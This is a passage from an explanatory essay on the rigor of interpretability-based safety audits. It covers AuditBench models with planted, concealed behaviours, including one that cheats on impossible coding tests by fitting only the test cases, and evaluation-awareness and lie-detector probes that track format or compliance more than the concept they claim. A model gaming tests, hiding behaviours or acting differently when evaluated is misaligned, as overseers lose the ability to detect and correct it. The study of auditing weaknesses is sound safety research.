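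How the researchers planted and concealed a behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which combined demonstrations with strong concealment. In the example at the start of this section, an auditor with a 22% detection rate who found nothing would be almost as uncertain as before the audit.

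The scoring behind these rates is also lenient, because an audit counts as a success if any one of the auditor's ten guesses is right. An auditor who has to name one behaviour, or decide whether there is one, faces a harder task. Running the same agent on unmodified Llama would show how often it reports a plausible behaviour when nothing has been planted.

### Why a good tool may not help

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test did not always help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

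The agent never tried the plain text completion tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. With this tool, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that scaffolded text completion reliably revealed in document-trained models.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. With Petri's transcripts, the agent tested the model directly about a third as often as without them.

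The agent sometimes failed even when it had correct evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. The SAE tool reported features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The same tool made a clear difference in other cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared when users discussed specific laws. In the document-trained model with weaker concealment, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and eight of 16 with SAE features. But the agent also found it in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, so finding it did not require access to the activations.

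A tool's score alone is therefore a poor substitute for the whole audit's detection rate, much as a software injection cannot reveal a fault in LIGO's mirrors. The results also depend on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less scaffolding, and human experts might interpret the SAE features better than Haiku did.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

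All of this matters for safety only if planted behaviours resemble those that arise by themselves. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a reason to doubt it. They studied 33 models that other training runs had specialised narrowly, for example on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and, for each of the first five token positions, calculated

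δ_j = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before) at position j.

When the researchers translated this average, δ_j, into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were related to the training topic, depending on the model. If fine-tuning affected only the relevant topics, δ_j should reveal little about them. The researchers also added δ_j to the activations while a model answered ordinary requests, and the model produced text resembling its training data. With δ_j added, the baking model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by starting something like a recipe.

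They then gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces remained readable when they compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training, although that comparison should have added many other differences. Chat training itself left little or no readable trace.

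Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ_j with the original model's. In all three models tested, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. In Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model, predictions on ordinary text improved, as expected if overfitting is the cause. In Gemma 3 1B they got slightly worse, but replacing the activation along other directions had a similar effect.

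A behaviour that emerges gradually from varied training data might not leave the traces that narrow training does. A pipeline that relies on those traces could then find every planted behaviour and still miss the natural ones. In that case, the 10% limit from 30 successes would apply only to behaviours planted in the same way.

In AuditBench, an agent failed in most runs when using tools that do not compare a model with its original version, so planted behaviours are not always easy to find. The results also fit the overfitting explanation, since models trained on documents about a single behaviour were easier to audit than models whose training data were half ordinary conversations. However, the two groups differed in other ways that could also explain this result.

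A planted signal also doesn't have to be realistic to reveal a bad pipeline. If a method misses a behaviour that leaves strong traces, it will probably miss a subtler one. So failing this test is more informative than passing it, as with synthetic features.

Minder and colleagues' main remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts their agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. But mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so some of the traces may have faded because the model learned less. To test this, researchers would need to compare models in which the planted belief is equally strong. Minder and colleagues also caution that mixing may leave traces that this method can't detect.

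Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future model with a real problem. Researchers could also vary the strength of the planted signal, as LIGO does, for example by training models that show a behaviour in 50%, 10% or 1% of relevant conversations. They could then report the weakest signal that the pipeline detects.

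LIGO can plant realistic signals because general relativity predicts the shape of a real one, but no comparable theory predicts how deception that nobody planted would appear in a model's activations. Faults that developers have already found in ordinary models could serve as more natural test cases, though they may be easier to find than the faults that remain undiscovered.

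## How much does the result depend on the analyst's choices?

Null models and planted signals test one fixed pipeline, but researchers usually have many reasonable pipelines to choose from. To study whether a model represents deception, a researcher has to pick a layer, token positions, a way of averaging, a set of prompts, a method and a cutoff. With three reasonable options for each of these six, there are 3⁶ = 729 pipelines, and a paper may report only one. Its result could be typical of the 729 or an outlier. This is a problem even if the researcher honestly runs a single analysis, because another researcher might have made different choices.

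### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) measured how much brain imaging results depend on the analyst's choices. They gave 70 teams the same functional MRI scans of 108 people who were accepting or rejecting gambles. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about how activity in particular brain regions relates to features of the task. Each team analyzed the data as it normally would and answered yes or no to each hypothesis.

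No two teams used the same pipeline. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams reported a significant result, while for each of three others only 5.7% did. For the remaining five, the share was between 21.4% and 37.1%. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, where an even split would be 50%. For every hypothesis, at least four pipelines gave a significant result, so a researcher who wanted a positive finding could always have obtained one with methods that a real laboratory uses.

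The clearest predictor of a positive answer was the smoothness of a team's statistical map, meaning how similar neighbouring voxels were. Yet the amount of smoothing teams deliberately applied did not significantly predict their answers. The extra smoothness apparently came from other steps, such as how they modelled head motion, so teams may not have known they were making an influential choice. Mistakes also caused some of the disagreement. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others, and four of these teams had failed to separate the response to a possible gain from the response to the task as a whole.

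In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that readers have interpreted this study too pessimistically. They think the teams mostly found similar patterns of different strength, and the cutoff for significance turned these differences into contradictory answers. If the cutoff is 3, teams that measure 2.9 and 3.1 disagree about the hypothesis despite having nearly the same result. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same cutoff and the same definition of each region to all the maps, they found about as much disagreement as before. But the patterns also differed. The average correlation between two teams' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, depending on the hypothesis, and from 0.44 to 0.85 within the largest group of similar maps.

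Combining the maps recovered information that the yes-or-no answers had lost. Only one hypothesis had the support of most teams, but the combined analysis supported four. Researchers who bet on the share of teams that would report a significant result generally bet too high, even if they had analyzed the data themselves.

Greater expertise may not make analysts' results more consistent. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 social-science teams analyzed one dataset. A quarter of their estimates were significantly negative, 16.9% were significantly positive, and most of the rest were not significant. Neither the researchers' competence nor their prior beliefs explained the spread. Analysts can agree more when an effect is well established. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* compared 38 analyses of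 brain blood-oxygen recordings made using light. In its group-level dataset, at least 80% of the analysts agreed on five of seven hypotheses, and they agreed less on hypotheses with weak support in earlier research.

### Selecting and testing with the same data

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which researchers find no change in neurons' average firing rate after a manipulation. They then divide the neurons by their initial rate and find that the slow ones sped up while the fast ones slowed down.

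Noise alone can produce this result. Suppose every neuron really fires 10 times a second, both before and after the manipulation, and each measurement gives 8 or 12 with equal probability. The neurons measured at 8 before the manipulation will average 10 afterwards, an apparent rise of 2, and those measured at 12 will also average 10, an apparent fall of 2.

Choosing a brain region has the same effect. Suppose a study measures 1,000 independent voxels in 20 volunteers, and none of the voxels has anything to do with the task. In any volunteer, each voxel is equally likely to be more active during the task or during rest. A given voxel has a probability of 0.0013 of being more active during the task in at least 17 of the 20 volunteers, but there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will be. An analyst who selects that voxel and tests it on the same 20 people will get p ≈ 0.001, which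 looks convincing. In 20 new volunteers, the same voxel would be more active during the task in about 10.

A correction for 1,000 tests would prevent this error, but only if the analyst remembers searching 1,000 voxels. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* notes that researchers often alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first.

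Circular analysis also exaggerates effects that are real. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% in each of 12 layers, and a test set of about 180 items gives each measurement a standard error of three percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring layer will score about 85% on average. The extra five points come from choosing the layer after seeing the scores. The same happens when a researcher picks an SAE feature or a steering strength using the same prompts that produce the final score.

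### Muon g−2 and the hidden clock

Physicists sometimes use blind analysis, in which they hide the answer from themselves until they have settled on their methods. One example is the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and acts like a tiny magnet. Its magnetic strength g is slightly greater than 2, and physicists measure the excess as a = (g − 2)/2. Virtual particles of every kind contribute to a, so a gap between the measured and predicted values could reveal an unknown particle. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had found such a gap, so the Fermilab analysts knew which answer would cause excitement.

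At Fermilab, muons circle in a magnetic ring while their spins rotate relative to their direction of travel. They emit positrons when they decay, and the number of high-energy positrons reaching the detectors rises and falls about 229,077 times a second. The analysts combine this frequency with the strength of the magnetic field to calculate the muon's anomalous magnetic moment, a.

Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, describe how they hid the answer. The clock that timed the detector signals should have run at 40 MHz, but physicists outside the collaboration set it to a secret value between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. An analyst who assumes 40 MHz gets

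reported frequency = true frequency × 40 / (secret clock frequency in MHz).

If the secret setting is 39.998 MHz, the reported frequency is too high by 50 parts per million, or about 11 cycles per second. The possible settings spanned 50 parts per million, roughly 400 times the uncertainty of the final result. So nobody could tell whether a change in method moved the answer towards Brookhaven's value or towards the theoretical prediction.

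In *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025), five teams analyzed the frequency, and each added its own secret offset in software so that it could not adjust its result to match the others. After finishing and reviewing their analyses, the teams switched to a common secret offset and compared results. The comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses used for the average, and fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion. The collaboration then froze every part of the calculation before learning the clock's true frequency.

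The final value, from six years of data, was 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Twenty versions of the frequency analysis agreed within the expected statistical variation. The 70 brain-imaging teams agreed far less, but the physicists had an easier task in one respect, because they had a detailed formula for the shape of the signal and could reject any analysis that left unexplained oscillations in the data.

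### Errors that blinding cannot prevent

Hiding the answer stops analysts from favouring the result they expect, but it does not correct faulty equipment or code. According to *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024), two physicists set a secret clock to hide the answer in the earlier data, but Aguillard and colleagues later had to make three corrections to the earlier results. They had underestimated the effect of small changes in detector sensitivity, did not fully understand some brief magnetic disturbances, and had given one part of a correction the wrong sign. Together, the corrections shifted the result from the second and third years by 98 parts per billion, about half its stated uncertainty. The collaboration settled the corrections before unblinding the newest data, so it could not have chosen them to make the old and new results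 agree.

Blinding an experiment also does not protect the prediction that physicists compare it with. The theoretical value published in 2020 disagreed with the measurements, but the 2025 value agrees with them. Almost all of the change came from calculating one term with computer simulations of the strong nuclear force instead of data from particle collisions. A blinded interpretability study could likewise measure a direction correctly and still compare it with a poor definition of deception.

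### Same data, different seeds

The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights is a choice with no scientific meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

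By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on one feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to the feature paired with it in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who trains one SAE can therefore miss features that another seed would have revealed, so the absence of a deception feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

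How much an SAE's features depend on the random seed varies with its design. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose also cite earlier work in which more than 90% of features recurred, but those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, with a penalty on total activation. In their own tests, SAEs with ReLU and this penalty were more stable than the newer TopK design. Overlap between seeds fell as they added features and rose with longer training.

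In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, which they defined as recurring in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. This overlap is higher than in Pythia and Llama. Both groups found that the exact matching rule makes little difference, so the gap is probably due to the different model and smaller dictionary.

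Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a set of stable features from the SAE's reconstruction worsened the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because these are active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. The removal result seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that GPT-2's most important features rarely recur, but that low recurrence was confined to the top of the ranking and was partly due to PC1.

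Two SAEs can disagree about every individual feature and still describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has the features

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

No feature in the second SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the first, so none match at the 0.7 threshold. But both sets of features span exactly the same three-dimensional space.

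Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. These subspaces have an effective size of roughly 60% of all dimensions, so some overlap would occur by chance. Stronger evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

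They also reproduced the pattern in synthetic data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred in nearly every run. So crowding into a small subspace is enough to make features unstable, but it may not cause all the instability in real models.

Longer training did not eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs had almost none (0.3%), but they explained less of the variance than TopK SAEs at about the same sparsity (83.3% compared with 89.2%). Seed stability did distinguish trained from untrained models. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although the automatic descriptions could still score well.

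### Patching and circuit discovery

Activation patching has no random initialization, but the experimenter still has to choose a metric and a corrupted prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Zhang and Nanda (2024), who show that patching results are sensitive to the design of the experiment.

For example, suppose that in the John-and-Mary task one component signals that a person's name should come next and another signals which name. If the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, the first component has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. If the corrupted prompt is an unrelated sentence, patching the first component raises the logits of both names equally, which raises the probability of "John" but doesn't change the difference between the two logits. Of the four combinations of corrupted prompt and metric, only the unrelated sentence with probability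 as the metric would find the first component.

The choice of metric also changes the measured size of the effect. In Nanda's example, a patch that raises the logit difference to 0.769 recovers exactly half of the gap between the corrupted and clean prompts. If the experimenter instead measures the probability of "John" when only the two names are possible, the value is 0.986 on the clean prompt, 0.061 on the corrupted prompt and 0.683 after patching, so the same patch recovers 67% of the gap. An experimenter who keeps only components that recover more than 60% would keep this one only when using the probability metric.

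Circuit discovery requires such decisions for many components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Méloux and colleagues (2025) for the finding that the resulting circuits vary with minor experimental choices. Cutoffs probably contribute, as they did in the brain-imaging study. Suppose ten components have true scores between 0.09 and 0.11, the cutoff is 0.10, and changing the prompts shifts each score by about 0.02. Two experiments will disagree on nearly half of these components, even if their scores for the whole network are almost identical. Publishing the scores with the circuit would show readers which components were close to the cutoff.

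### What the remedies cost

Several practices can expose or limit the influence of these choices.

| Practice | Main cost | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several seeds | A training run for each seed | Features that depend on initialization | Faults common to all runs |
| Reporting all reasonable settings | A run for each setting | Results that need a particular setting | Errors in every pipeline |
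| Separate selection and test data | More prompts | Circular analysis | Flaws common to both sets of prompts |
| Preregistration | Time to plan | Changes of method after seeing the result | Differences between equally reasonable plans |
| Blinded labels | A second person to hold the labels | Tuning towards the expected answer | Wrong labels and faulty code |

An analyst needs more seeds to find features that appear in fewer training runs. With five SAEs, the chance that all of them miss a feature is about 3% if it appears in half of runs and 77% if it appears in 5% of runs. Researchers can also merge the results of several seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from different SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible features to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one.

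Running every reasonable setting is easier for a language model than for a brain study, because software can repeat the analysis without new volunteers or scans. Combining the results requires care, however. If K pipelines each have error variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

s² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

With 70 pipelines and ρ = 0.8, averaging removes only about 20% of the variance. An analyst who treated the pipelines as independent would expect it to remove almost 99% and report a standard error about 7.5 times too small. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* addresses inference from many pipelines run on the same data and applies its approach to maps from 55 of the 70 brain-imaging teams. The approach assumes that all the pipelines are correct, so researchers still have to identify the wrong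 ones separately.

Splitting the data is probably the easiest protection against circular analysis. The researcher chooses the layer, feature or region using one set of prompts and calculates the final score on another. Testing on half of the prompts makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large, but selection no longer inflates the score. The split has to separate prompt templates as well as individual prompts. If the deceptive answers in both halves are longer than the honest ones, a probe that detects length will still score well.

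Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before seeing the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the reforms that psychology and the social sciences adopted after many findings failed to replicate. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend it but point out that it would not have made the 70 teams in their study agree, since each could have registered a different plan. A plan can also be too rigid for exploratory work, where researchers don't yet know which layer or method to specify. They could explore first, then register a plan for a test on new prompts.

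Blinding is possible in interpretability too. A colleague could give the analyst 20 sets of labels for the same activations, one real and 19 shuffled, and reveal the real set only after the analyst has fixed the pipeline. The shuffled sets would also serve as a null test, with a smallest possible p-value of 1/20. The blinding works only if the analyst doesn't see the prompts or answers until then, because an analyst who reads an obviously deceptive answer can guess its label.

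## Do safety probes and steering effects track the concept or something else?

A reproducible result can still have a different cause from the one claimed, as BICEP2's dust signal did. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of texts in its training data, which may be length rather than honesty. Length would then be a confounder, a property that varies with the concept under study and could produce the result in its place.

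Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, illustrates the problem. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass its safety evaluations but could act differently with real users. Researchers have tried to detect this recognition with probes on the model's activations and to suppress it by steering.

### Tests, or prompts that look like tests?

Probing studies usually compare benchmark questions with ordinary users' requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out that the two also differ in layout, since benchmark items have a fixed format, often a question with four lettered answers. To separate layout from purpose, Devbunova used four groups of prompts, one for each combination of the two, and read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token. Devbunova trained a standard probe on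 only ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and a balanced probe on 80% of the prompts from all four groups. The table gives the balanced probe's results on the other 20%.

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe says "evaluation" (%) | Balanced probe says "evaluation" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
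| User requests | Deployment | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark items | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe labelled nearly all the rewritten requests "evaluation". Length cannot explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups. Tone cannot explain it either, because the probe labelled almost none of the requests "evaluation" when the rewriting model gave them a formal academic style but no benchmark layout. Pre-filled answers in some early rewrites had hidden part of the effect, and removing them raised the share labelled "evaluation" from 55–70% to about 94%.

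A small example shows why a probe responds mostly to format. Suppose benchmark format puts an activation at +10 along one direction and casual format at −10, while evaluation puts it at +1 along a perpendicular direction and deployment at −1. The standard training data contain only (10, 1) and (−10, −1), so the difference between the group averages is (20, 2). A probe along this difference gives a deployment request rewritten in benchmark format, at (10, −1), a score of 198, compared with 202 for a real benchmark question. If the training data contain all four combinations, format averages out, the difference becomes (0, 2), and the rewritten request scores −2.

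Balanced training removes this shortcut, but it is unclear what the balanced probe learned instead. Each group comes from its own source, so the probe could succeed by recognising the styles of MuTual and the rewriting model. The perfect score on MuTual makes this likely, since the opening line of an everyday dialogue has little to suggest a test. Those lines are also shorter than the user requests, so the probe could be using length. Testing the probe on datasets absent from its training would be more informative. Devbunova tested both probes on two such datasets, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe labelled any prompt "evaluation".

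Another difficulty is that Devbunova labels a rewritten request "deployment" because a user originally wrote it, but the model receives only the rewritten text. A person given a question with four lettered answers would probably also suspect a test. Some of the 94.5% may therefore be cases where the model infers a test from the layout, which would be a form of evaluation awareness. The experiment establishes that the standard probe follows layout, but not that the model has no representation of being tested. Devbunova used only linear probes on one 8-billion-parameter model and does not claim to have shown that such a representation is absent.

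### Length baselines and matched pairs

Other studies used weaker controls for format on larger models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) probed Llama-3.3-70B and measured AUROC, the probability that a random example of one class ranks above a random example of the other (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly reversed). The preferred probe scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length, 0.598 for one that counted special characters, and 0.517 for random probes.

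These baselines show that neither length nor punctuation alone would do as well as the probe. They don't rule out an unmeasured layout feature, and Nguyen and colleagues found more structured formatting among the individual prompts labelled as tests. The probe also tended to classify real users' maths questions as tests. The comparison with random probes slightly favours the trained probe, because the researchers used the same test set to pick the best of 80 layers and evaluated the random probes only at that layer.

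However, the training data had an advantage over Devbunova's standard set. In one example pair, both texts ask the model whether it is being evaluated, and only the answer differs, "(A)" for yes or "(B)" for no. Because the two texts have the same layout, a probe cannot learn benchmark layout from them. It could learn agreement instead, so the researchers balanced the answer letters across the training data.

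*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also used matched prompts, with 16 pairs contrasting phrases such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". In all six models tested, the resulting direction separated user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the conversations and the benchmark again differ in format, so format still confounds the test even though the training pairs were matched.

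They also compared the probe's score for each prompt with what the model wrote. A judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The rank correlation between the probe's and the judge's scores stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for random directions. This could mean either that the models seldom mention what they represent, or that the probe measures something other than the awareness the judge looks for.

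### Lie detectors under role-play

Lie detectors have the same weakness, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The study counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says by default.

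In the simplest comparison, only the false answers follow a role-play instruction, so a detector could succeed just by recognising that instruction. To prevent this, the researchers also placed the true answers after the same instruction.

They built three further tests in which truth and a confounder point in opposite directions. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one. In the persona-belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood. In the compliance test, the model must put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The detector compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

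| What the detector learned from | Separate instructions | Same role-play instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
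| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Chat statements plus ordered wrong answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.032 means that the detector scored the wrong answer as more truthful in about 97% of comparisons, so it was consistently measuring something inversely related to truth in this test. That something is most likely compliance with instructions. Chat models learn both to be honest and to follow instructions, so in ordinary training data a lie usually also breaks a rule. A detector that tracks compliance could miss a model that lies because its operator told it to, and could flag a model that tells the truth against orders.

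Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new detector in the last row on data that include questions the model is instructed to answer wrongly, so following instructions no longer always means answering truthfully. Its perfect scores on the confounder tests are expected, since the researchers designed the data with those confounders in mind. Its score of 0.976 under the shared role-play instruction is better evidence, because the training data contain no such personas. It scored at least 0.900 in both role-play comparisons on all three models.

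Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" detector was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored 0.171 under the shared role-play instruction, so none of the three tested confounders explains its failure.

### False statements without deception

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the same detectors on text that looks deceptive but deceives nobody. They used two probes from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on instructions to lie and on characters with a reason to lie. Both probes falsely flagged 87% to 100% of sarcastic remarks, answers in a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals and lines recited by an actor. In one example, an actor rehearses a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery.

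The probes did better, with false alarms below 36%, when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line or played a visiting alien. The choice of examples may explain some of this improvement. In the alien answer that the paper prints, the model correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there was no falsehood to trigger the probe.

The two sets of tests use different standards for when a detector should raise an alarm. Von Klinski and colleagues want an alarm when a model playing a medieval physician says something false, because the user is misinformed whatever the model's reason. Gupta and colleagues count an alarm on a model playing a medieval peasant as an error, because the character doesn't intend to deceive. The probe trained on characters with a reason to lie flagged 96% of the peasant's answers, while the probe trained on orders to lie flagged 4%. Which probe is better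 depends on whether an auditor wants to find falsehoods or deceptive intent, and a single score cannot serve both purposes.

The measures also differ, because AUROC compares scores within a test, while a false alarm rate depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose that on ordinary text a probe scores honest answers between 0 and 1 and dishonest answers between 2 and 3, and that role-play adds 4 to every score. The AUROC is 1 in both settings, but a threshold of 1.5 chosen on ordinary text flags every role-play answer, including the honest ones.

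Errors in the test material can add to the confusion. Gupta and colleagues found that in 27 of the 150 scenarios in DeceptionBench, a benchmark for measuring deception, at least one version of the prompt left out the fact the model was supposed to misrepresent. A model given that version could not lie about the missing fact.

### A signal that crosses formats and languages

If a deception probe detected only a prompt template, it should fail when the template changes. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested this on models from three families with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models' activations differ in dimension, so Nyoma represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. Nyoma trained probes to detect lies in one family and one format, such as role-play, then tested them on another family and another format, such as a bluffing game.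 Their mean AUROC was 0.821. Within one Qwen model, a probe trained on English lies about capital cities perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

Transfer between formats is better evidence than transfer between languages, since a translated role-play is still a role-play. But in each format the model lies because a prompt asks it to, so the probe may respond to the request for falsehood. The prompts for lies were also longer, about 73 tokens compared with 43 for the honest prompts. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler, transfer between languages remained perfect, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, perhaps because Phi-3 reacts strongly to the filler. Padding matches the number of tokens but lacks the varied content of a real instruction.

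Nyoma also proposes a sign of deception that needs no labels. Let σ₁, σ₂, … be the singular values of the matrix of activations for a text, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. The residual rank is

1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

the share left after the top eight directions. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.165 when a trained trigger word made the model lie, and 0.076 when the same model answered honestly. A second model, which had learned only the wrong answers, scored 0.077. Nyoma concludes that the higher value reflects a conflict with known truth, because the second model gives the same wrong answers without it.

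Only the lying condition contains the trigger word, and extra tokens can raise the residual rank on their own. If all n singular values were equal, the residual rank would be 1 − 8/n, which is 0.33 for 12 tokens and 0.43 for 14. A fairer comparison would use a trigger that led to true answers. In a later test on Qwen without a trigger, padding the honest prompts closed about a quarter of the gap.

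### "Reasoning" features that respond to a few words

Researchers often pick SAE features by comparing two kinds of text, which reintroduces the confounders. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Such reasoning also contains many words like "wait", "but" and "let".

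In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features whose activation differed most between text with and without reasoning. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature, typically three, into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model looked for counterexamples by writing texts without reasoning that activated the feature and rewording real reasoning until it no longer did. No feature passed every test.

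They also prove that sparsity can favour such verbal cues. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation consists of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a component that varies with the wording and spreads over many directions. The SAE's sparsity penalty λ shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets smaller ones to zero. Suppose the cue and the varied component each have length 1, the varied component spreads over 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8. Each varied coefficient is typically about 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so the SAE loses most of the reasoning this component represents. The theorem implies that at most about 5% of the component's squared length survives on average.

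Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response to any method of insertion, which makes a dependence on words easier to find. They also tested features one at a time, so they could miss reasoning that a model represents through many features together. Their evidence counts against labelling a single feature "reasoning", but the model may still represent reasoning in some other form.

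### Which token the probe reads

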